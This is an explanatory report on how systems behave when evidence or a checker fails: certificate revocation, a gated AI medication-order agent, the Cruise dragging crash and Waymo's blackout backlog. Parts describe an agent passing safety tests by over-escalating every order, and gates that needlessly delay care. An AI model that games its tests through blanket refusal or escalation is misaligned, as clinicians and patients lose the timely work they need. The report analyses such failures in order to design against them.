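A website's certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. If someone steals the key, the certificate authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, but browsers have to learn that it was revoked. For years, desktop browsers connecting to a site asked the authority's server whether its certificate had been revoked. If the server didn't answer, they generally accepted the certificate, which engineers call soft-fail and this report calls failing open. Rejecting the certificate would have been hard-fail.

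Adam Langley, a Google engineer, explained why in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), on his blog ImperialViolet. Hotel Wi-Fi may require a secure login page while blocking every other site, including the revocation server. A browser that needed an answer from that server before proceeding could never load the login page. Hard-fail would also have made each authority's server a single point of failure for all the sites that relied on it. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* warns that an outage of the revocation service would then be an internet outage. Revocation server outages were common. APNIC's *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2019) reports that 36.8% of the servers had at least one during the study.

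Soft-fail kept the web working but gave almost no protection. To use a stolen key, an attacker normally has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then block the revocation check too. Langley compared the check to a "seat-belt that snaps when you crash". ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) makes an exception for signed programs that arrive by email. Someone who can send an email can't necessarily block the recipient's revocation check, so a check that fails open still makes the attack harder.

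Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) argued for hard-fail in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. They thought it would warn users of the risk and put pressure on unreliable authorities, and that networks of cached copies could keep revocation data available. In their scans, more than 8% of certificates had been revoked, though the period included mass revocations after the Heartbleed security bug. Every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate when it couldn't get revocation data, and no mobile browser checked at all.

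Chrome had meanwhile moved to change notices. Google sent browsers a list of important revocations through its update system, so an attacker had to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. But the list had to stay small, and Liu and colleagues found it covered only 0.35% of revoked certificates. Many of the other revocations were administrative, with no sign of a stolen key.

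### How short-lived certificates changed the choice

Langley had also pointed out that certificates valid for only a few days would hardly need revoking. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023), a vote by certificate authorities and browser makers, has since made revocation optional for certificates valid for up to ten days, or seven from March 2026. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, now offers everyone certificates that last 160 hours. These contain no address for a revocation service, as ISRG's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* explains, so a browser never has to decide what to do when the service fails to respond.

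The decision moves from the browser to the certificate's renewal. If the certificate authority is down when a site tries to renew, the old certificate keeps working until it expires. A site that tries to renew halfway through the certificate's 160 hours has 80 hours for the outage to end before visitors see an error. Expiry still fails closed, but only after a long, predictable warning, and an attacker between the browser and the site can't extend the certificate's life by blocking a check.

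The weakness is that a stolen key can stay usable until its certificate expires. In the CA/Browser Forum mailing-list exchange *Following up*, one participant asked whether the industry was ready to leave a stolen key usable for up to ten days when the rules required revocation within 24 hours. The reply was that many browsers already did this by default. If a key is stolen at a random point in its certificate's lifetime, the key stays usable for half that lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day certificate and a little over three days for a 160-hour one.

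The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime of ordinary certificates from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, partly because a certificate is more likely to be wrong the older it gets. It also cuts how long an authority may reuse its check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to ten. Without that limit, an authority could issue a new certificate on old evidence, much as an agent could renew an approval without rereading the estimate. Let's Encrypt issues only short-lived certificates for numerical internet addresses, because those change hands more often than domain names.

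A payment gate can wait longer for a recheck than a browser can, because a claimant won't notice a ten-second delay. It can also refresh the fraud status well before the last answer expires. If it does so every hour and each answer is good for 7.2 hours, the fraud service can be down for about six hours before small payments begin to stop.

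## A medication-order agent with missing or conflicting records

Suppose an AI agent drafts medication orders in a hospital, using a list of what the patient already takes. Some patients can't wait half an hour for a drug, but if the list is out of date, the order may duplicate a drug. HSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge*, an English safety investigation, describes a patient who received two anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots) at once because information about her medicines was poorly passed on at discharge.

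### A contract for the agent's authority

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, uses a medication order to illustrate a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules for what an agent may do as its evidence changes. The contract is a specification, not a deployed system. It has six parts:

- a boundary that sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need review and those it may never take
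- a test of which software components are fit for which task
- a policy that picks the next step
- the reviewer's role, credentials, deadline and maximum workload, and the person responsible for the safe fallback
- a record that every step must leave
- a set of mandatory gates, each of which returns pass, fail or unknown

The policy can choose among eight steps: run a component, verify evidence, retry, switch to another component, escalate, defer (hold in a safe state), act or stop.

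In this example, the patient's medication list is stale, so the order fails the gate that requires fresh and traceable information. The agent fetches the list again, which uses one of its limited retries. The order still needs approval from a clinician with the right credentials, so the agent escalates. If the clinician approves, the gates run once more before the order goes out, and the approval lapses if the record or the order has changed since it was given. If no qualified clinician can answer by the deadline, the agent must defer or stop and must never treat silence as approval.

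The permission rule can be written as:

Permit = [next step is "act"] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

Each g is the result of one gate (1 for pass, 0 for fail, ⊥ for unknown), and ∧ means "and". A single 0 or ⊥ blocks the order.

The alternative is to add warnings up into a risk score, which can let an order through despite a serious warning. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's example in which three warnings have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and an action is refused if the total reaches 0.6. If a stale medication list were the 0.45 warning and no other warning occurred, the order would go ahead. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings that can each occur alone, the score matches the strict rule only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one warning is enough to refuse.

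Zabolotnii tested the gates on coding agents, not medication orders. In 174 constructed cases, the final version let through none of the 87 faulty file changes, but Zabolotnii had already corrected it after seeing what it missed in the same cases. A model from another company then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates, and the gates let through 35 of 79 faulty changes. Of the 62 faulty changes that the gates were meant to detect, they missed 16, or 26%. A strict rule can't catch a fault that no gate checks for. For example, if no gate compares the dose with the patient's kidney function, a dangerous dose can pass every gate.

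The rule for an unavailable reviewer has had the least testing. It appears in 18 hand-written sequences of events, where a version that assumed a reviewer was always available got two wrong. A later test of 72 simulated attempts, mostly to merge code, never led to a deferral. In that test, a separately written program that also tracked versions and approvals always made the same decisions as the contract. None of these tests measured what happens to patients while an order is on hold, and Zabolotnii acknowledges that failing closed can harm patients by delaying care.

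### When a failed lookup becomes "no allergies"

Before ordering a penicillin antibiotic, the agent looks up the patient's allergies. Song's four labels for evidence, which the paper doesn't apply to medicine, would work like this:

| Label | What the lookup returns | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | A penicillin allergy, or a code for "no known allergies" | The record makes this statement |
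| Empty match | No entries, though the search worked | Perhaps only that nobody asked |
| Lookup error | A timeout | Nothing about allergies |
| Stale | A copy saved eight months ago | What the record said then |

Health-record software can already express some of these differences. Oracle's *allergy intolerance* describes an interface in which "no known allergies" has its own code and an empty response means that nobody asked about allergies. SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?* explains that in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, an empty list can include a code for why it is empty.

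A program that reads the record can still confuse a missing value with a real zero. Song demonstrates this with a small program that allocates electricity to data centres. One version used a common programming shorthand that replaces a missing value with zero. When one site's record was missing, it reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts that it had no evidence for. A version that checked the evidence first reported that it had too little evidence and named the site. When the site's capacity really was zero, both versions correctly reported the shortage. The test had only three cases and didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how often agents make this error.

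If an allergy lookup times out and the program continues with an empty list, a rule that blocks penicillin for anyone with a listed allergy won't block the order, even if the patient is allergic.

Even without AI involved, patients have died because a recorded allergy didn't reach the person giving the drug. *Stephen Cassidy* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2023), a coroner's report, describes an avoidable fatal reaction to the antibiotic ceftriaxone. The allergy was in Cassidy's national summary record, but hospital staff had no routine or easy way to open it. NHS England (2023) responded that a paramedic had read the record and included the allergy in the handover to the emergency department.

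A lookup that succeeds can also return a wrong answer. *Margaret McNaughton* (Lees, 2025), another coroner's report, describes a woman whose hospital notes listed no known drug allergies. Nobody could establish where that entry came from, though she had reportedly told paramedics and a nurse that she had none. But the hospital's web portal had recorded a penicillin allergy in May 2023, and her GP's record listed one too. The prescriber, who had not seen her, ordered a penicillin-based antibiotic, and there was no evidence of any allergy check. Her heart stopped within 25 minutes of the dose. Staff resuscitated her, but she died eleven days later, and the coroner found that neglect had contributed to her death.

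Song's label for that entry would have been "resolved", so the label needs a source and a date. The hospital later told staff to confirm every allergy status from two sources, but the coroner inferred that similar incidents continued, which is a reason to build the rule into the ordering software. The two sources must also be independent. Community Pharmacy England's *Harm from incorrect recording of a penicillin allergy as a penicillamine allergy* warns that staff sometimes pick penicillamine, an unrelated drug, from a menu by mistake. Record sharing then spreads the error to other records.

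### Abstaining, escalating and asking for clarification

When the agent can't place an order, its next step should depend on the reason. If the allergy lookup has failed, it should abstain, which means withholding the order and naming the missing evidence. If someone has to accept a risk or settle a disagreement, it should escalate to a clinician accountable for the decision. If the request itself is unclear, it should ask whoever made it. For example, a doctor might write "continue his usual capsules" for a patient who takes two strengths of the same drug. The agent should ask that doctor which strength to order, since a senior colleague wouldn't know what the doctor meant.

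A vague refusal leaves a nurse to work out what went wrong. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, without an added rule about pausing, only about half of its refusals named the unmet condition. Their external check always names it by design. The display also matters, and Song warns against software that shows "insufficient evidence" on a green card marked "Confirmed".

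Song also proposes counting avoidable abstentions, where the agent stopped even though it had the evidence and authority to continue. Otherwise an agent could pass its safety tests by sending every order to a doctor.

### Two records, two doses

*Medication not given* (2024), a report by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, describes an 85-year-old man with Parkinson's who went to an emergency department with back pain after a fall. He took co-beneldopa, which contains levodopa, a drug the brain converts into the dopamine that people with Parkinson's lack. His capsules came in two strengths, with 50 and 200 milligrams of levodopa. His son told the doctor that he took one of each four times a day, but the summary of his GP record listed the larger capsule three times a day, with none in the morning. His morning dose was 250 milligrams of levodopa according to his son and 50 according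 to the summary.

Both the GP surgery and the Parkinson's clinic were closed for the evening. The doctor asked a consultant, who advised following it up in the morning. In the meantime, the doctor prescribed the dose in the summary record. Nobody followed it up, and the summary record was wrong. Clinic letters had listed both capsules four times a day since March 2021. The GP's system contained a note about increasing the larger capsule to four a day, but the note was in a field that does not transfer to the summary.

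An agent facing the same conflict can't rely on taking the newer source. The son was the newer source here and was right, but in McNaughton's case the newest entry was wrong. An entry's date shows when someone typed it, not when anyone last checked the fact. Fetching the summary record again would have returned the same wrong dose with a new timestamp, which could satisfy a gate that tests only for freshness.

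The agent could instead follow the more authoritative source, as the hospital did. Song recommends that the owners of the data agree in advance which source prevails, or when the agent must stop and report the conflict. Such a ranking helps only if it reflects which source is likely to be right about the particular fact. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Oriel Vasey*, the patient's family said she had taken penicillin before with good results. Her GP couldn't remove the recorded allergy because it had come from an official source, so doctors repeatedly ruled out penicillin, their first choice. The coroner found no evidence that this changed the outcome.

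A third option is to find an action that is safe whichever source is right. The son and the record agreed on seven of the eight daily capsules, so the agent could have proposed those seven immediately. Leaving out the eighth is safe only if the record is right, because otherwise the patient loses most of his morning levodopa. With some other drugs, only too high a dose is dangerous in the short term, so the lower dose is safe either way.

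The last option is to ask a clinician, but the consultant had no better evidence than the doctor. The specialists who did know the dose were available on weekdays from 09:00, an hour after the morning capsules were due. Someone therefore had to decide without them. Suppose missing the eighth capsule would be four times as harmful as giving one too many, and let q be the chance that the son is right. Giving the capsule is better when:

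4q > 1 − q, or q > 0.2

With that invented ratio, following the son could be the better choice even if the doctor believed the record was probably right. A clinician has to judge the real ratio, but the agent can help by showing both doses with their sources and dates and stating when the decision is due.

The best plan would have been to order the seven agreed capsules and escalate the eighth that evening. The morning check also needed a named person and a deadline, both of which Zabolotnii's contract requires for a review. If nobody is responsible for returning to a decision the agent defers, the patient stays on the dose the agent first guessed.

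### What waiting costs

The conflicting records explain only one of the ten doses the man missed or received late. He was due 18 capsules while in the emergency department. Seven were never given, as far as the records show, and three were at least an hour late. Four of the seven were missed because nobody had yet prescribed the drug.

Two more were missed because of how the hospital recovered from a computer outage. While the electronic prescribing system was down, the doctor used a paper chart. When the system came back, staff treated the paper chart as redundant, but the new electronic prescription didn't start until 16:00, so neither covered the noon capsules. A gate needs a plan for the end of an outage, so that actions approved or held under the fallback aren't lost when normal checking resumes.

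The man had taken the first four capsules on time because he had his own supply and his son's help. On the second day, a doctor told the son to take the medicine home because the hospital would provide it. This removed a fallback that didn't depend on a working record system or a prescriber. The man later lost the ability to swallow and died four weeks after moving to a ward. Parkinson's was among the causes on his death certificate, though a single case can't show that the missed doses caused his death.

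According to HSSIB, taking levodopa more than 30 minutes late can worsen symptoms and, in serious cases, lead to a life-threatening condition. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Time Critical Medication QIP 2025 National Report* (2026) found that patients in 122 emergency departments received only 33.8% of levodopa and insulin doses within 30 minutes of the expected time. Of the doses that staff were supposed to give, 40% were more than six hours late or never given. The average delay was 185 minutes overall and 37 minutes for patients who took their own medicine. Those patients were probably less ill, which would explain some of the difference, but the college recommends self-administration for people who can do it safely.

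Omitted doses also account for a substantial share of the worst medication errors. *Bedside Medication Management* cites a UK study in which they caused 18% of the medication incidents that led to death or serious harm. Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Three in 10 drug-related deaths in acute care due to omitted medicines* reports a study in which 31% of 229 deaths linked to errors in giving medicines in English and Welsh hospitals involved an omission. Neither figure gives the risk from one late dose, which a designer would need to set a time limit on a hold.

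Escalation is slow in a crowded department. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine found that when a patient's named clinician identified a time-critical medicine, they did so an average of 178 minutes after arrival. If an agent gives clinicians 30 minutes to respond, many reviews are therefore likely to time out. Faster identification is also not enough to get doses to patients on time. A hospital in Northampton added a mandatory question about time-critical medicines and raised the share of patients identified within 30 minutes from 59.7% to 73.2%, but the share of doses given on time did not improve.

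Penn Medicine describes a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, an anticoagulant, together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. The review board stopped the trial after six months because the alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four patients came to harm. A gate that blocks because a lookup failed has less reason to delay treatment than this alert, which responded to a dangerous drug combination.

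### Routine and emergency drugs

One fallback can't suit every drug, because the threshold D / (D + H) depends on the harm from delaying or refusing an order (D) and the harm from a wrong one (H). In an example with invented scores, a wrongly ordered daily cholesterol tablet might score 50 for harm and a day's delay 0.1, so the gate should block the order once the chance of harm exceeds about 0.2%. For an adrenaline injection to treat a severe allergic reaction, a wrong dose might score 5 and a refused one 1,000, which raises the threshold to 99.5%.

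| Drug | If a record is missing or stale | If no clinician answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol tablet | Hold and retry | Defer to the next day |
| Levodopa | Order what the sources agree on and escalate the rest | Alert a second clinician before the dose is due; let the patient continue their own supply if staff have judged it safe |
| Antibiotic for a serious infection | Propose one that is safe even if the patient has the suspected allergy | Call the emergency team |
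| Adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction | Let the bedside clinician's order through and log the skipped check | The clinician at the bedside decides |

The table is an illustration, and a hospital's clinicians and pharmacists would have to set the real entries. The substitute in the antibiotic row may work less well than the first choice. Insulin pumps that adjust the dose themselves need different rules, since no clinician approves each change.

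The gate should not be able to stop a clinician who has decided to give an emergency drug. McNaughton's heart stopped within 25 minutes of receiving the antibiotic. If a gate had held the treatment for her reaction for 30 minutes while it waited for a record, her heart would have stopped before the hold ended.

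## The Cruise collision of 2023: a fallback manoeuvre that caused injury

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. Almost immediately it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with severe injuries. Cruise had designed the pullover as a fallback to get the car out of traffic after a crash, but it was safe only if the car's software had correctly located her.

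Cruise commissioned two investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and released both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The reports are the fullest account of the crash, though Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The redactions cover much of the section on how the car chose its response to a collision.

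### Two impacts and two stops

The empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The table gives Exponent's times, counted from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

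| Time (seconds) | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer | 19.1 |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
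| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Rises to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest with a rear tyre on her legs | 0 |

Investigators disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian only by braking the moment she landed, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the car had earlier warnings. The car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

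There is no such dispute about the pullover. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle can't safely continue its trip, its software is designed to bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The vehicle gets there through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over to the kerb or braking to a halt in its lane.

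A minimal risk condition (MRC) is the vehicle's version of a safe state, but the name overstates how safe it is. Koopman notes that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. The definition also describes only where the vehicle ends up, so a car parked at the kerb can satisfy it regardless of how much harm it caused on the way. Cruise's notes from a meeting with regulators used "MRC" for the pullover itself, which makes the manoeuvre's risk easier to overlook.

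The robotaxi had stopped within 1.78 seconds of the impact, but 0.05 seconds later it moved again to find a better stopping position.

### The fact the pullover needed

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response to a collision based on the other road users involved, the part of the car that was hit, and the apparent severity. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to the car making an emergency stop and staying where it was. A side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over.

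The software inferred the location of the impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. The woman was low on the ground and close to the bumper, so the car's body hid most of her from the lidars, the laser sensors used for this tracking. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

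An error in the car's map also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule for where to stop, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed put even after misjudging the impact.

Exponent found that the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when choosing its response, so losing the "pedestrian" label made no difference, and better recognition of people would not have helped at this stage. The software lacked the pedestrian's position. It had only a poor track of her, which it used as if it were good. A gate that tested the quality of the track before allowing the car to move would have returned no verdict, and could have kept the car still.

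The car had other evidence that someone was underneath it. Running over her had triggered the anti-lock brakes, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman argues that the car's recent history was enough reason to require permission from remote staff before it moved again, because it had been tracking a pedestrian and had lost her around the time of a collision.

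### Why the existing fallbacks did not help sooner

Cruise already had a sensible series of fallbacks for equipment failures, with less demanding manoeuvres for more severe failures. With a moderate malfunction, the car would pull over to a safe place. If it lost part of its main driving system, it would slow gradually while steering out of high-risk areas such as intersections. If it lost the whole main system, it would brake quickly in its lane.

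But only malfunctions triggered this series, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car had lost track of the pedestrian it had just hit, but this did not count as a malfunction, so the car could still use a manoeuvre that depended on knowing where she was.

A check on wheel speeds eventually ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, which made a wheel slip. Because the wheel speeds no longer matched, the car entered a degraded state and stopped. This check required no information about a pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel's report indicates that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

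### A fallback should need less evidence

Pulling over safely requires more evidence than stopping in place. The car needs working steering, the location of the kerb, and evidence that the path to it is clear and that nobody is under or against the car. Staying stopped after a collision requires little more than working brakes and evidence that the car has hit something. Even stopping requires some information about location, because a railway crossing is a bad place to stop.

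| Situation | What the car knows | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor fails on a motorway, with no collision | The other sensors show a clear path to the shoulder | Pull over |
| The car scrapes a parked van | Where the van is, and that nobody is near | Pull over |
| The main driving system fails | Too little to steer safely | Stop in the lane |
| The car hits a person or an unidentified object and loses track of it | Only that it hit something | Stay stopped and ask for help |

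The general requirement is that a fallback must depend on less evidence than the action it replaces. Counting facts isn't enough, however. A short pullover at 7.7 mph probably needs fewer facts than driving across a city, but both need the position of a pedestrian the car has just hit. If M is the set of facts that are missing and E is the set that a fallback needs to be safe, the fallback is usable only if the two sets have nothing in common:

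E ∩ M = ∅

Because designers can't predict which facts will be missing in a particular crash, they should order the fallbacks so that each needs only some of the facts required by the one before, and the last needs almost none. The software should choose the first fallback whose required facts it can confirm. In this crash, the software couldn't confirm the pedestrian's position, so it should have skipped the pullover.

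This rule would have worked without anyone predicting the crash. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reports that Cruise staff called the sequence an "insane hypothetical", and replies that a pedestrian being thrown into another lane is quite foreseeable. Either way, the fallback only needed a rule for hitting something whose location was unknown.

### The case for pulling over by default

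A car stopped in a traffic lane is also dangerous, because another driver may hit it from behind and it may delay an ambulance or a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. Koopman suggests that pressure from these complaints may explain why Cruise's cars pulled over so quickly, although the published investigation gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for a separate recall in 2024, Cruise also acknowledged that unexpected braking could lead a driver following closely to hit the car.

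These dangers justify moving only if the chance that someone is underneath is below the earlier threshold, D / (D + H), where H is the harm of dragging someone and D is the cost of staying put when nobody is underneath. Suppose H is 5 million dollars. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, as here, a minute stopped in the lane might cost 100 dollars on average, including delays and the small chance of a rear-end crash. The threshold is then about 1 in 50,000. On a motorway, where the next vehicle could arrive at full speed, the same minute might cost 40,000 dollars, which raises the threshold to about 1 in 125.

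These figures are invented, but a car that has lost a sensor and hit nothing would be below both thresholds, while a car that has just hit a presumed pedestrian and has not located that person would be above both.

Moving the robotaxi also had little benefit. It was already in the outermost lane, beside a bike lane separated by flexible posts, and the Nissan had stopped next to the robotaxi. Most of the harm from blocking a lane builds up over minutes, so the robotaxi could have stayed still briefly before deciding whether to move.

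The car had requested remote assistance but didn't wait for an answer. Staff connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the first stop. Waiting for them would have cost about 5 dollars at 100 dollars a minute. According to interview notes, one remote operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator to verify this. Remote staff can be slow to answer, as Waymo's were in the San Francisco blackout, but a car can stay still until they do.

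Staying still would have given rescuers time to decide how to free the pedestrian, although it would not have undone her first injury and she would still have been under the car. When firefighters arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car immobilised and then lifted it with heavy rescue tools.

One crash isn't enough to show that pulling over is a bad default. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and pulling over may have prevented other crashes that nobody recorded. The evidence supports a narrower rule that after hitting a person or an unidentified object, the car should stay where it is until it or a human can establish that moving is safe.

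### The recall and the penalties

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023 and recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise stated that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The recall report doesn't explain how. The update may have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, or it may have made the car stay put when that estimate was doubtful. A better estimate would have prevented this error, but only staying put when in doubt would also protect against estimates that are still wrong, provided the software can detect that they are unreliable.

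Two days before the pause, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. The DMV found that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury, and that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It also cited misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car.

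The department's order states that the video Cruise showed the department on 3 October ended when the vehicle first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably obscured it, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. The firm found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead, but it had not interviewed the regulators.

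Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the second movement, and NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 imposed a penalty of $1.5 million. Two months later, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000. The agreement deferred prosecution for three years, provided Cruise met its terms. Claims Journal (2024) reports a further $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information.

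Cruise made all three payments because of what it told regulators or failed to tell them. The manoeuvre itself led to the recall and the part of the suspension that concerned the cars' safety.

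## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: too many requests for human confirmation

Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco moved off after a collision without consulting its remote staff. On 20 December 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, blocked traffic there because they were waiting for a response from remote staff. A substation fire had cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's San Francisco customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune reports that some cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking and didn't cross, while others stopped mid-intersection and forced drivers to swerve around them.

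Waymo's software already treated intersections with dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes the software asks a remote worker to confirm that crossing is safe. The worker gives advice but doesn't drive the car. The car waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly, but that evening requests arrived faster than staff could handle them.

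In terms of safety gates, each request put the crossing on hold and escalated the decision to a person. Waymo's account doesn't mention a time limit on the hold.

### What happened that afternoon and evening

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
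| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day |

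The times come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. In one, Waymo (2026) disclosed that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. A summary of a later city hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The stops also include some in ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, which is more consistent with a late answer to a confirmation request than with a broken car. In the rest, at least 63 stops, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car.

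The other filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 incidents involving robotaxis, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency believes the true number of incidents was much higher, because its staff were busy with work more urgent than filling in reports. It also concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the outage.

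The hotline that first responders use to get a stopped Waymo car moved was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to it and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

### How a short surge becomes a long wait

An invented example shows how the backlog could grow. Suppose 30 remote staff each answer one request a minute, or 1,800 an hour between them. On a busy evening with 1,500 requests an hour, a car waits a few seconds. During a blackout, 2,400 arrive. Staff fall behind by 600 an hour, so after one hour 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait for all of them:

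600 ÷ 1,800 per hour = 1/3 hour, or 20 minutes

After ten minutes, 100 requests are waiting and the delay is more than three minutes. A 60% rise in requests has lengthened the wait from seconds to minutes, and the wait keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. The backlog also outlasts the surge, because even if requests fall to 1,200 an hour, staff need another hour to clear the 600 waiting requests. This may be one reason the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended service, although cars returning to the depot also had to cross intersections with dark signals.

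The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In a real fleet they would slow down, because a waiting car doesn't ask again. Suppose there are 800 cars, each car asks three times per hour of driving, and staff can answer 1,800 requests an hour. The backlog levels off when 200 cars, a quarter of the fleet, are stopped in the road waiting, because the 600 cars still moving send exactly 1,800 requests an hour. The wait is then about seven minutes.

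Stopped cars can also make the queue of requests slower to clear. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures of the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. Staff may need to free the blocking car before the others can move, which is hard if the system treats each request separately. If five cars stuck behind it get their answers first, they can't act on them, and the answers may be stale by the time the road clears. Smith suggested that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

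Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. The cars in the queue were correctly following their rule, which supports his view. But that rule, which makes a car wait for an answer, is part of the car's design, so better management would have solved only part of the problem.

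Waymo probably had fewer remote workers per car than in the example. In February, Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had requested confirmation at once, and all 70 workers had handled only those requests at one minute each, the last car would have waited nearly 12 minutes.

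### When every car loses the same evidence

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a broken signal or a badly parked lorry. If each of 800 cars asks once every two hours, staff who can answer thirty requests a minute receive about seven. More than thirty will almost never arrive in the same minute by chance. In a blackout, all the cars lose the same evidence, the traffic signals, so their requests are no longer spread out. They compete for the same substitute, a few minutes of a remote worker's time.

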